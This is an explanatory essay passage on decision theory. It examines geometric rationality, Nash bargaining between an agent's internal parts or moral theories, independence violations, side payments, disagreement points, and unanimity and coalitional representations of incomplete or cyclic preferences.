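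The lottery in the third row violates betweenness, the consequence of independence that a mixture cannot be better or worse than everything in it. The couple prefer this lottery to both cities, although neither spouse prefers it to both. A geometrically rational whole can prefer a mixture to everything in it, but it never ranks a mixture below everything in it, because a mixture's score is at least the probability-weighted average of the scores of the lotteries in it.

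The same feature resolves the cases that were problems for the weighted sum. In Diamond's example, giving the theatre ticket outright to either person scores 0, and tossing a coin for it scores 1/2. If two agents have linear utility in ten cakes, the score is highest when each gets a share equal to its weight, so an agent with weight 0.6 gets six cakes. A small change in the weights then changes the split only slightly, whereas under a weighted sum it could shift all ten cakes from one agent to the other.

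### Fairness and cases that never happen

If no offer comes, the couple go to Atlanta even though they now rank Boston higher. Garrabrant defends this by arguing that their concern for fairness is "non-local" and extends to what would have happened if Bob had got the offer. Bob can accept a worse result in this case because the plan would have served him so well in the other. The couple therefore refuse to pay a penny to switch to Boston.

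The coin toss relies on the same reasoning. If the lottery with a 1/4 chance of Atlanta comes up Atlanta, the couple could compare the two cities again and prefer Boston. A reader of Garrabrant's post objected that randomising one's own actions makes no sense, because an agent cannot be uncertain about what it is already doing. The couple can answer this by tossing a physical coin, but they must then treat the outcome that did not occur as a reason to stick with the one that did.

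It is harder to say which unrealised cases should count. Garrabrant also considers a couple who had accepted the offer without ever discussing Atlanta and Boston before the job's funding disappeared overnight. They might follow the plan they would have made in advance, but that plan depends on when they imagine making it. If Bob's chance of an offer was 5 percent in May and 80 percent in June, a plan made in May would name Boston as the backup and a plan made in June would name Atlanta. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a December 2025 reconstruction of the theory, calls the couple's original choice "wisdom". But it also raises the concern that the approach may be intractable, because discovering a new option can reverse the agent's preferences between old ones.

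Another reader proposed preserving independence by describing the outcomes more fully. Atlanta after a failed application could have a different utility from Atlanta when there was never a job, just as losing a fair toss for the theatre ticket might differ from being passed over. That would justify Atlanta as the backup when the offer had an 80 percent chance. But if the chance had been 5 percent, the couple would have preferred Boston after the same failed application. The new utilities would therefore have to depend on both what happened and how likely the offer had been, and it is unclear what the couple would gain by calling them utilities.

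### Is it a preference at all?

One commenter objected that when the offer fails, Bob still wants to live in Boston, whatever he agreed to earlier. Garrabrant replied that the post was about the couple's preferences, and asked whether the commenter thought Bob could have preferences if the couple could not. The commenter answered that this depends on the definition of "preferences". They granted that a group may have good practical reasons for using a rule like Garrabrant's, such as limited information or the need to keep its members honest. But they considered the rule a decision procedure rather than a preference, because Harsanyi's theorem shows that only a weighted sum gives the group anything with the properties we expect of preferences. The rule also has established names, such as Nash bargaining and proportional fairness, and the commenter thought that calling it "geometric rationality"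 misleads people into thinking they have found an argument against the VNM axioms.

Garrabrant's question is still a good one. If having parts that compromise disqualifies the couple, it may also disqualify Bob if his mind consists of parts. The commenter is right about the history of the rule, but the appeal to Harsanyi is circular because the theorem assumes that the whole satisfies independence, which is the point in dispute. If "preference" means a ranking that satisfies the VNM axioms, the couple have none, but they still have a complete and transitive ranking they can use to decide where to live.

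### Side payments

A more damaging objection is that the couple could do better by compensating each other. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one, perhaps by taking over chores they dislike equally. If the offer fails, they can move to Boston and Bob can give Alice 1.5. Alice then has 2.5 and Bob has 1.5, so both are better off than in Atlanta, where they would have 2 and 1.

Garrabrant accepts this. If the spouses can transfer as much as they like at a fixed exchange rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate and compensate each other. The geometric ranking leads to the same choice, because a larger total can always be divided to produce a larger product. The couple would then choose the city with the highest total, which is Boston whenever California is unavailable, and their choice of city would no longer violate independence. But Garrabrant assumes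 that efficient compensation is impossible, and chose the example of deciding where to spend the rest of one's life to make this assumption plausible.

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how much bargainers can lose without side payments. In its example, Alice and Bob must divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. With a disagreement point of zero and no side payments, the Nash solution gives each of them 50 tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If side payments are possible, Bob can take all the tokens and pay Alice $500 million, which leaves him with as much as before and gives her a billion times as much.

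A reader objected that this division places no value on Bob's better exchange rate, since Alice would also get $500 million if her tokens were worth as much as his. The reply was that the surplus requires both people's agreement, so they have equal claims to it, although Bob should first recover anything he spent to acquire his ability. Another reader thought a purely self-interested Alice should expect no more than a dollar. Transfers increase the total but don't settle how to divide it.

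Drives and moral theories have no money, but they may be able to trade across decisions. For example, the ambitious and sociable parts could exchange weekday hours for weekend hours. The more trades are available, the less reason the whole agent has to violate independence in any one decision. The geometric ranking is most useful when one decision matters far more than the others and nothing else can make up for a loss in it.

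### Where the zero comes from

As with the Nash solution, the ranking depends on the zeros of the parts' utilities but not on their units. Suppose we add 10 to all the couple's utilities, which leaves each spouse's own preferences unchanged. Boston now beats Atlanta by 143 to 132, and it also wins as the backup to California, by 204.6 to 203.84. The preference for a lottery between the two cities also disappears. Any addition above 6.2 removes the reversal between the two plans. The larger the addition, the more closely the ranking resembles one by the plain sum, because a gain of 1 becomes nearly the same percentage increase for everyone.

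So the couple violate independence only if zero is fairly close to the outcomes they are considering. Zero also has to be low enough that no utilities are negative, because the geometric average makes no sense for negative utilities. Utilities of zero also cause problems. Chicago is worth 0 to Alice and 5 to Bob, while Dallas is worth 0 to her and 1 to him. The geometric average is zero for both cities, so the couple would be indifferent between them even though Bob prefers Chicago and Alice doesn't mind.

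Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, suggests that zero should represent an achievable default world, so that everyone can have at least zero at the same time, and that an account of agents' boundaries (roughly, what others may not do to them without their consent) might help define it. This suggestion does not yet define the zero. It also fits people better than drives, since it is unclear what one drive may not do to another.

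Some quantities have a natural zero, such as money or the number of coconuts someone owns. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* tries to build more complicated goals from such quantities. For example, one part's utility is a person's body temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and another's is 197.2 minus that temperature. The product of the two utilities is highest at the healthy temperature of 98.6, whereas their sum is the same at every temperature. The construction fails below 0 and above 197.2 degrees, where one utility is negative, but no one could survive at those body temperatures.

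Another option is to replace each part's utility with the probability that the whole does what that part wants most. Zero then means the part never gets its way. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* shows that the best lottery gives each part's favourite a probability equal to the part's weight, so Alice and Bob would toss a fair coin between Atlanta and Boston. But this measure gives no value to compromises. The ambitious and sociable parts, who would each get 0.75 from a mixed weekend, would instead toss a coin between work and friends, for an expected utility of 0.5 each.

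### Combining agents that are already combined

A couple may join a larger household, and a drive may consist of smaller drives. If geometric rationality is to describe agents at every level, combining all the smallest parts at once should give the same result as combining them into groups first.

When every part's zero is fixed in advance, it does not matter. Suppose a couple has weight 2/3 in a household and Alice's mother has weight 1/3, and that Alice and Bob have equal weights within the couple. The household's score is

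(EU_Alice^½ × EU_Bob^½)^⅔ × EU_mother^⅓ = EU_Alice^⅓ × EU_Bob^⅓ × EU_mother^⅓

The weights multiply, so each of the three has a weight of 1/3, as they would if Alice and Bob had never formed a couple. If the couple and the mother had equal weights instead, Alice and Bob would have 1/4 each and the mother would have 1/2. A group must pass on its members' expected utilities for the lottery as a whole. If it instead scored each outcome and then averaged the scores, it would become an ordinary VNM agent and lose its members' interest in tossing coins.

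The trouble starts when each group has a disagreement point of its own. A couple who could do well by themselves will want to count their gains from that position. Write s_B and s_C for the scores of two equally powerful groups, and d_B and d_C for the scores they would reach without each other. Bargaining between the groups maximises

(s_B − d_B)(s_C − d_C) = s_B s_C − d_C s_B − d_B s_C + d_B d_C

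The first term on the right is what we would maximise if all the members bargained together, and the last term is a constant. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* observes that the two middle terms break the equivalence. They vanish only if both fallback scores are zero, and a group's fallback score is zero only if at least one member gains nothing from belonging to it.

For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Alice's mother can save 12 by living together, each has linear utility in their share, and each would save nothing alone. If they bargain as three individuals, each gets 4. Now suppose any two of them could save 6 without the third. If Alice and Bob have already formed a household, they can expect 3 each without her mother, so their fallback score is 3. Maximising (s_B − 3)^⅔ × EU_mother^⅓ gives Alice and Bob 5 each and her mother 2. If Alice had first formed a household with her mother, Bob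 would get 2 instead. The shares therefore depend on who joined whom first, even though the people and their weights are the same.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* treats this as a setback for Garrabrant's hope that one rule could apply at every scale, but also as a possible explanation of why groups exist. A neighbourhood may want its own representative because bargaining as a bloc changes the result. If a state or household can leave, it would be unrealistic to ignore its fallback. A person's drives cannot leave, so there is less reason to give each group of drives its own disagreement point, and the simple rule of multiplying weights is easier to defend.

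Even with fixed zeros, someone has to decide how finely to divide the agent. Suppose a person has ten equally weighted drives, each interested in a different hobby, and time for only one hobby this evening. Under the geometric ranking, the best option is to choose among the ten at random, however much better one of them might be for the person overall. Garrabrant warns that an agent divided too finely would "effectively never" maximise anything, and proposes combining closely related drives with a weighted sum and using the geometric average only between the larger groups. Within each group, the weighted sum may then sacrifice one drive's interests entirely to another's. No formula determines where fairness between the parts should stop, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* says that a theory without such a boundary would be preferable.

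## Bargaining power as a measure of how much an agent cares

The weights in Garrabrant's geometric average are bargaining powers, which work differently from the weights in a sum. A person who cares twice as much about work as about leisure could express this with either kind of weight, but the two kinds lead to very different ways of spending time.

One of Garrabrant's examples is an agent two-thirds of whom wants to save the world, while the other third wants to play video games. Suppose the agent works for a share w of its time, working full time is worth k to the first part, and playing full time is worth 1 to the second. If the fractions are weights in a sum, the agent maximises

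⅔ × kw + ⅓ × (1 − w)

This is highest at w = 1 if k is above ½, and at w = 0 if k is below ½. If saving the world is worth a trillion times as much as a lifetime of games, the agent should work all the time, even if the working part's weight is only one in a million.

If the fractions are bargaining powers, the agent maximises

(kw)^⅔ × (1 − w)^⅓

Changing k only changes the units of the first part's utility. The Nash solution does not depend on those units, so the best w is ⅔ whatever the stakes. A large weight lets a part win more of its conflicts, but a part with a tiny weight can also win more of them if its stake is large enough. Bargaining power instead gives each part a share that the other cannot take away by having more at stake.

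### Work and games in five worlds

The agent can improve on a fixed split if its work matters more in some circumstances than in others. Garrabrant considers five equally likely kinds of world, in which a given amount of work has an effect of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The agent decides in advance what share of its time to spend working in each kind of world, and these shares are labelled p₁ to p₅. Working two-thirds of the time in every world has a total effect of ⅔ × 15 = 10 and leaves a third of the time for games.

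Suppose first that a single part wants as much gaming as possible across all five worlds. The agent then maximises

(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅)² × (5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅)

Cubing the score removes the fractional powers without changing the ranking. The best plan is to play all the time in worlds 1 and 2 and work all the time in worlds 3, 4 and 5. The total effect is 12, and the agent spends 40 percent of its time on games, so both parts do better than under the fixed split.

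We can check this by adding a small amount of work, ε, in world i. The effect rises by a fraction iε/12, which counts double because the effect is squared, and gaming time falls by a fraction ε/2. The change therefore raises the product only if i is greater than 3. In world 3 the two changes balance exactly, but any further move towards games there lowers the product.

Garrabrant objects that this plan assumes gaming in any world satisfies the wish to play games equally well. Someone in world 5 gets nothing from the games they would have played in world 1. A preference is local if it concerns only the world the agent turns out to be in. One test is to ask the part, before it knows which world it is in, whether it would rather have more gaming concentrated in a few worlds or less gaming spread equally across all of them. A part with local preferences chooses the equal spread. The wish to save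 the world may not be local, because a person might care equally about every world they could have been in.

To respect local preferences, Garrabrant replaces the single game-playing part with five, one for each world, and divides its power equally among them. Each has power 1/15 and cares only about the time for games in its own world. Writing E for the total effect of the work, and raising the score to the fifteenth power, the agent now maximises

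E¹⁰ × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄) × (1 − p₅)

We can multiply the last five factors by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 without changing which plan is best. The score is then a product of fifteen numbers that always add up to 150, because the ten copies of E add up to 10E and the other five numbers add up to 150 − 10E. Numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal, so each should be 10. In world i, this means 10i(1 − pᵢ) = 10, so games take 1/i of the time and work takes (i − 1)/i. The total effect is then 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, as required.

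| Parts | Share of time spent on work in worlds 1 to 5 | Total effect | Time for games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for work, one for games | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 40% |
| One for work, one for games in each world | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | about 46% |
| One for work and one for games in each world | 2/3 in every world | 10 | about 33% |

The last row is the fixed split, which the agent would also choose if it bargained only after learning which world it was in. The middle plan has the same effect as the fixed split and leaves more time for games. In world 1 the agent does no work, but this doesn't exploit the working part, because that part cares about the other worlds too.

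However, the middle plan gives the game-playing parts in worlds 4 and 5 only 25 and 20 percent of the time, less than the third they would get under the fixed split. If the fixed split were the disagreement point, they would refuse the plan, and no other plan could help the working part without taking time from one of them. Garrabrant allows that there may be a case for playing more games than the plan includes, because the parts in other worlds are not there to enforce the bargain.

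The plan can also become extreme when the stakes are very uneven. If work in world 5 had an effect of 50 instead of 5, the same bargain would have the agent play games all the time in worlds 1 to 4 and work for 10/11 of the time in world 5. Someone in an ordinary world would do nothing to help others and justify this by saying that they would have worked hard in a world where it mattered more. This justification works only if they really would have worked hard in that world.

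Wanting to spread games across worlds does not show that there are five separate parts. A single part could want the same thing because the first hours of gaming are the most enjoyable. If its utility in each world is the square root of its gaming time, the bargain gives games 100, 36, 16, 9 and 6 percent of the time in worlds 1 to 5, or about a third overall. Separate parts have a stronger claim, because none of them can be compensated with games in another world.

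### Moral theories as bargainers

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash solution to someone who has some credence in each of several moral theories. Each theory has a bargainer whose power equals the person's credence in that theory. The idea is related to the "moral parliament", which *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes as having delegates for each theory in proportion to the person's credence in it.

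The main rival is to score each action by a weighted sum, with credences as weights, and choose the action with the highest score. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for doing it.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, illustrate the difference with Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60 percent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40 percent credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d percent to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

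0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

She should therefore give everything to deworming. If we double the second theory's numbers, the total becomes 460 − 0.8d, and she should give everything to soup kitchens.

Under the Nash solution, with each theory's worst result as the disagreement point, Jane maximises d^0.6 × (100 − d)^0.4, where d is the percentage she gives to deworming. She therefore gives 60 percent to deworming, and doubling either theory's numbers doesn't change this. Many people find such a split attractive. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

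Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are less impressed, because the Nash solution ranks splitting Jane's fortune equally with giving all of it to one cause by lottery, with a 60 percent chance of choosing deworming. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would accept the lottery as just as good. The Nash solution discourages options that are good on one theory and bad on another, but it depends only on each theory's expected utility, so it does not rank an option that is safe on every theory above one that is a gamble on every theory with the same expected utility.

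They also leave the disagreement point open. If it consists of each theory's worst results, they suggest considering only results on the Pareto frontier. For Alice and Bob, this would stop Dallas from affecting the choice between Atlanta and Boston, because Atlanta is better than Dallas for Alice and just as good for Bob. But Chicago, worth 0 to Alice and 5 to Bob, is on the frontier, so adding it would still change the outcome from an even chance of Atlanta or Boston to Boston for certain.

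In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness that puts the theories on a common scale by normalising their range or variance. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls it an open question which is better.

### Should the stakes matter?

Suppose someone has 60 percent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 percent credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. If it is fine, they slightly prefer it to vegetarian food. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it may well be appropriate for this person to refrain from eating meat. But with two options and worst results as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives a 60 percent chance of eating meat, however slight the preference for it, which looks like a serious fault.

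The same insensitivity is more attractive when an agent has very low credence in a theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient but knows there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Maximising expected choiceworthiness could require her to devote nearly all her time and money to insects. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proposes alternatives that avoid this, based on ways of aggregating social welfare.

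Bargaining limits this kind of fanaticism but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose Heiyau has 99 percent credence in a common-sense theory and 1 percent in a theory on which insects matter, and each theory's bargaining power equals her credence in it. Spending all her resources on people is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and spending them all on insects is worth the reverse. If disagreement is worth 0 on both theories, the worst result for each, the Nash solution gives insects 1 percent of her resources. But if disagreement is worth −200 on the common-sense theory and 0 on the other, insects get everything. Moving a hundredth of the resources back to people would then raise the common-sense theory's gain over disagreement by only 0.005 percent and lower the other theory's gain by 1 percent. The first change counts for less than the second, even though the common-sense theory has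 99 times as much bargaining power.

Bargaining can also respond to stakes when a theory treats one choice as more important than another, a difference that requires no comparison between theories. Suppose two theories assign utilities of (1, 0) to one option, (0, 1) to a second and (0.7, 0.7) to a third. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the Nash solution selects the third option whenever each theory has at least 30 percent credence. But in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) found that "Nash voting", which is a different method, almost never chose a compromise in a trolley problem. The theory with slightly more credence could impose its favourite option.

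If the two theories' stakes in the meat case are comparable, bargaining ignores important information that expected choiceworthiness uses. If they aren't, saying that more is at stake on one theory can only mean that the choice is unusually important by that theory's own standards. Bargaining can take this into account, but only if it covers other choices as well.

### How to group decisions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral theory. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The common-sense theory strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. The table gives the utilitarian theory's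 number first.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny considers the decisions separately and uses the worst results as the disagreement point, she should toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected utility of 0 on both theories. If she considers them together, she should let two people die and reduce extinction risk. This is worth 9 on both theories, because it follows each theory on the decision that matters more according to that theory.

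The joint decision is clearly better, but it is hard to say how many decisions to include. Nobody can plan for every choice they might face, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. They call this the problem of small worlds. Expected choiceworthiness avoids it if the theories agree that the issues are separate, because the best combination is then the best choice on each issue.

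Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters at once, but she cannot decide on a detailed plan for the rest of her life. They add that expected choiceworthiness has a similar problem when it relies on normalisation, as when narrow methods recalculate the scale for each decision.

This reply gives a reasonable stopping point, but it makes the right choice depend on the agent's planning ability. Two people with the same moral beliefs could have different obligations because one can think further ahead. The reply also leaves open whether to include decisions that the agent could have made but no longer can. An agent that learns it is in world 1 before making any plan can decide only what to do there. It would then work two-thirds of the time, whereas an agent with a plan for all five worlds might not work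 there.

### Splitting a part

If a rule gives each part equal bargaining power, a part can gain by splitting in two. An agent with one part that wants to work and one that wants to play games would spend half its time on each. If the game-playing part counts as two identical parts, the agent would spend two-thirds of its time on games.

Dividing the original power between the copies prevents this, because x^a × x^b = x^(a + b). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that someone with credence in two identical versions of a theory therefore acts as if they had the combined credence in one. By contrast, if someone follows only the theory with the highest credence, their choice depends crucially on how we count theories. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines 98 theories with 1 percent credence each that all rank option A best and option B worst, and one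 theory with 2 percent credence that ranks them the other way round. Under this rule, the person would have to choose B, although they are 98 percent sure that it is the worst option.

This protection applies only to exact copies. In the five-world example, dividing the game-playing part's power among five parts raised its share from 40 to 46 percent, because each new part cared about a different world. If all five had cared about total gaming time, their share would have stayed at 40 percent. So an agent can't use the arithmetic of powers to decide how to divide its preferences. It needs an independent reason to treat a preference as local, such as a test of whether the part would accept fewer games here in return for more elsewhere.

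### Where the powers come from

For moral theories, credence is an obvious source of power. If power depends only on credence, and splitting a theory into copies that divide its credence must make no difference, then the copies' powers must add up to the original theory's power, so power must be proportional to credence.

But bargaining power proportional to credence does not guarantee a proportional share of resources. Lloyd gives the example of someone with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 percent in one that favours helping future generations. The second theory's utility is linear in its charities' share of the money, but the first theory is risk-averse, and its utility is the square root of its charities' share. If the disagreement point is a lottery in which each theory's chance of control equals its credence, the health charities get only about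 half the money. If the disagreement point is instead each theory's worst result, they get 3/7. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share.

Lloyd therefore uses credence to divide the person's resources among the theories, rather than to set the theories' bargaining power. Each theory's bargainer starts with a share of the money and time, then trades with the others. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) defends a similar approach, as do Kaczmarek and colleagues. If no bargainer can gain by trading, the money stays divided in proportion to credence, whatever the theories' attitudes to risk.

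Trade can prevent a proportional split from being wasteful. Suppose a donor's credence is split equally between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If each theory's bargainer funds its favourite cause, the donations cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. If both bargainers instead pay for bed nets against malaria, the result is worth 3 on each theory, so they agree to do that. In another of Lloyd's examples, one theory favours climate research and the other favours donations to global health. The first theory's bargainer can buy some of the second's working hours, so that the person spends more time on research and gives all their money to health charities.

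The approach works less well for choices that cannot be divided. Suppose someone has 10 percent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90 percent that they should not. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider giving each theory a chance of deciding equal to its credence, which would mean a one-in-ten chance of pushing him. One of them finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to choose the option the lottery would be most likely to select. This avoids leaving the killing to chance, but a theory with 10 percent credence would then never determine a choice between two options unless its bargainer could offer something in return.

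Bargaining over theories also requires each theory to satisfy the VNM axioms. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that some moral theories do not, and that they don't know how to include those theories. Lloyd counts this as another reason to replace the Nash solution with a different rule for trade.

Drives have no credences, so it is less clear what the fractions in Garrabrant's example measure. One could infer them from how the agent divides its time and then use them to predict its other choices. But an agent that devotes 3/7 of its resources to a cause might have a part with power 3/7 and linear utility, or a part with power 0.6 and square-root utility. To infer the part's power from its share, an observer needs to know its attitude to risk and the zero point of its utility. Otherwise the powers are a decision about how much each drive should count, which the agent has to defend.

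Raising a part's power when a choice is especially important to it can have perverse results if the powers are set separately for each action. *Accounting for Context* (2026) adjusts credences in this way, based on features of the situation. Suppose one action has utilities of 10 and 1 on two theories, and another has 11 and 2, so the second is better on both theories. If the powers are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first action but 0.6 and 0.4 for the second, the first scores about 7.9 and the second about 5.6. The agent then chooses the first action, even though it is worse on both theories. Using the same powers for every action in a decision prevents this.

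## Acting only when the parts agree

An agent that cannot defend any particular weights or bargaining powers can still act on the preferences its parts share. Under the unanimity rule, the whole finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when every part does, and strictly prefers it if at least one part strictly prefers it too. If two parts have opposite preferences between two lotteries, the whole does not rank them. The rule needs no common scale or disagreement point, because it compares each part's expected utility from one lottery only with that part's expected utility from another.

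### What the couple can and cannot rank

Atlanta gives Alice and Bob utilities of 2 and 1, and Boston gives them 1 and 3. A lottery that yields Atlanta with probability p and Boston otherwise gives Alice 1 + p and Bob 3 − 2p. Any increase in p helps Alice and hurts Bob, so the couple cannot rank the two cities or any two different lotteries over them. As with the army and the priesthood, making one option slightly better would not settle the choice, so the couple does not find the cities equally good.

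California is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob. The couple prefer it to Boston, because Bob gains and Alice loses nothing, but they cannot rank it against Atlanta. They also rank some lotteries between California and Atlanta above Boston. With a 7/9 chance of Atlanta, Bob expects 3, the same as in Boston, and Alice expects about 1.78 instead of 1. If the chance of Atlanta were any higher, Bob would prefer Boston.

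The rule satisfies independence, so the couple can't reverse their preferences as Garrabrant's couple do. It avoids this inconsistency by leaving Atlanta and Boston unranked, both when California is unavailable and when the couple have an 80 percent chance of going there and need a backup.

### The expected multi-utility theorem

A weighted sum with positive weights also respects every unanimous preference, so unanimity may look like a minimal requirement that any sensible rule would add to. But if we drop completeness, the remaining VNM axioms require nothing more. For any agent that satisfies them, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries L and M,

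L is at least as good as M if and only if EU_u(L) ≥ EU_u(M) for every u in U

This is the expected multi-utility theorem. The original continuity axiom requires a mixture exactly as good as a middling option, and there may be no such mixture when parts disagree. The theorem therefore needs a different form of continuity, which concerns limits. If the probabilities in two lotteries gradually change, and one lottery is at least as good as the other at every stage, it must still be at least as good when the probabilities reach their final values.

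Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suggested the idea without giving details, according to *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022). In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a theory parallel to theirs for incomplete preferences, but his 1964 correction reported that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if the continuity assumption is stronger. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved the exact result for a large class of outcome sets, including all finite ones.

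When the list of outcomes is finite, the proof treats a move from one lottery to another as a shift of probability between outcomes. A shift is acceptable if the new lottery is at least as good as the old one. Independence implies that this depends only on the shift's direction, not its size or starting point. Transitivity implies that two acceptable shifts in a row make an acceptable shift, and continuity implies that the limit of a sequence of acceptable shifts is acceptable. The acceptable shifts therefore form a closed convex cone, a wedge-like shape whose tip represents no change. Any such cone is bounded by flat surfaces through its tip. Each surface corresponds to a utility function whose expected value rises for shifts on the cone's side of the surface and falls for shifts on the other side. A shift is acceptable exactly when it doesn't lower the expected value of any of these utility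 functions.

With infinitely many outcomes, whether the theorem holds depends on the details of the continuity assumption. For lotteries that each have finitely many possible results, Leonetti proves that a natural version of the theorem holds when the outcomes can be listed in a sequence, but can fail when there are too many to list, as with the points on a line.

The set of utility functions is unique apart from changes that never affect whether the parts agree. Suppose the couple add a mediator whose utility is the sum of Alice's and Bob's. The mediator approves of everything they both approve of, so their joint preferences stay the same, and an observer cannot tell from them whether there is a mediator. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) avoids choosing among such sets by taking every utility function compatible with an agent's preferences. With finitely many options, unanimity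 among all these functions reproduces the agent's ranking exactly.

Adding a copy of a part doesn't change what the rule allows, so a part can't gain by splitting in two, whereas it could if each part had equal bargaining power. But the rule also doesn't depend on how much support a part has. A moral theory in which someone has 0.01 percent credence can block a change as effectively as one in which they have 99 percent.

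### Coalitions and circular preferences

Unanimous preferences are always transitive, so the rule cannot describe an agent that chooses in a circle. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, drop transitivity as well and ask what follows from independence alone. They represent an agent by a family of coalitions, where each coalition is a set of parts with VNM utility functions and a part may belong to several coalitions. The rule is that

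L is at least as good as M if and only if every coalition has a member u with EU_u(L) ≥ EU_u(M)

So a coalition can block L in favour of M only if all its members strictly prefer M. Any preferences that satisfy independence have a representation of this kind, as long as every lottery is at least as good as itself. Adding the other axioms constrains how the coalitions overlap.

| Conditions added to independence | Structure of the coalitions |
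|---|---|
| None | No restriction |
| Completeness | Any two coalitions share a member |
| Completeness, continuity and no cycles of strict preference | At least one part belongs to every coalition |
| Completeness, continuity and transitive strict preferences | There is only one coalition |
| Transitivity and continuity | Every coalition has one member, as under the unanimity rule |
| Completeness, transitivity and continuity | There is one coalition with one member, as in the VNM theorem |

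Overlap between coalitions ensures completeness. If the agent could not rank L and M, one coalition would unanimously prefer L and another would unanimously prefer M. A part in both coalitions would then prefer each lottery to the other, which is impossible.

The flats that differed in rent, commute and size give an example of a cycle. Suppose each attribute is a part, and any two parts form a coalition.

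| | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Flat C | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The rent and size parts prefer A to B, the rent and commute parts prefer B to C, and the commute and size parts prefer C to A. The whole therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though its preferences satisfy independence and completeness. Any two of these coalitions share a part, but no part belongs to all three.

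Lotteries don't resolve the cycle. A lottery with an equal chance of each flat gives every part an expected utility of 4/3. For each flat, two of the parts do better with the lottery, so the whole prefers the lottery to every flat in it. An agent with transitive preferences that satisfy independence could not have this preference. But the whole prefers a coin toss between A and C to the equal lottery, because the coin toss gives the rent part 1.5 and the size part 2.

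If one part belonged to every coalition, this could not happen. No coalition could block that part's favourite outcome, because the part would never agree to the change. Hara and colleagues show that an agent without strict cycles therefore always has a sure outcome that is at least as good as any lottery. They also show that such an agent can still behave in a way that has long puzzled economists, who find in experiments that people often choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but demand more money to give up the large one. Two coalitions with a part in common can produce this pattern if one determines the choice and the other the selling price.

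Aguiar and colleagues use coalitions in the opposite way, counting one option as at least as good as another if every member of some coalition thinks so. Their example is a shopper with three moods, each a coalition of several selves. The selves in the stoic mood all prefer 21 units of vegetables to 10 units each of vegetables and chocolate. Those in the flexible mood all prefer that mixture to 10.8 units each of chocolate and meat, and those in the hedonistic mood all prefer the chocolate and meat to the vegetables. The shopper's preferences are circular, but any two moods share a self, so the shopper never reverses a preference between the same two bundles.

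The two versions differ most clearly when an agent has a single coalition containing all its parts. If the parts disagree, Hara and colleagues' rule treats the options as equally good, while Aguiar and colleagues' rule leaves them unranked.

### Committees that keep what they have

When a ranking has a gap between two options, an agent can't use it to choose between them. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth proposes that the agent keep whatever it already has. He imagines a committee choosing a pizza, with one member who wants pepperoni and another who wants mushrooms. Any change needs both members' approval. If the committee has a plain cheese pizza, it will accept either topping. It will not switch from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni, but it will trade either one for a pizza with both toppings. The committee never trades in a circle, because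 no trade makes either member worse off.

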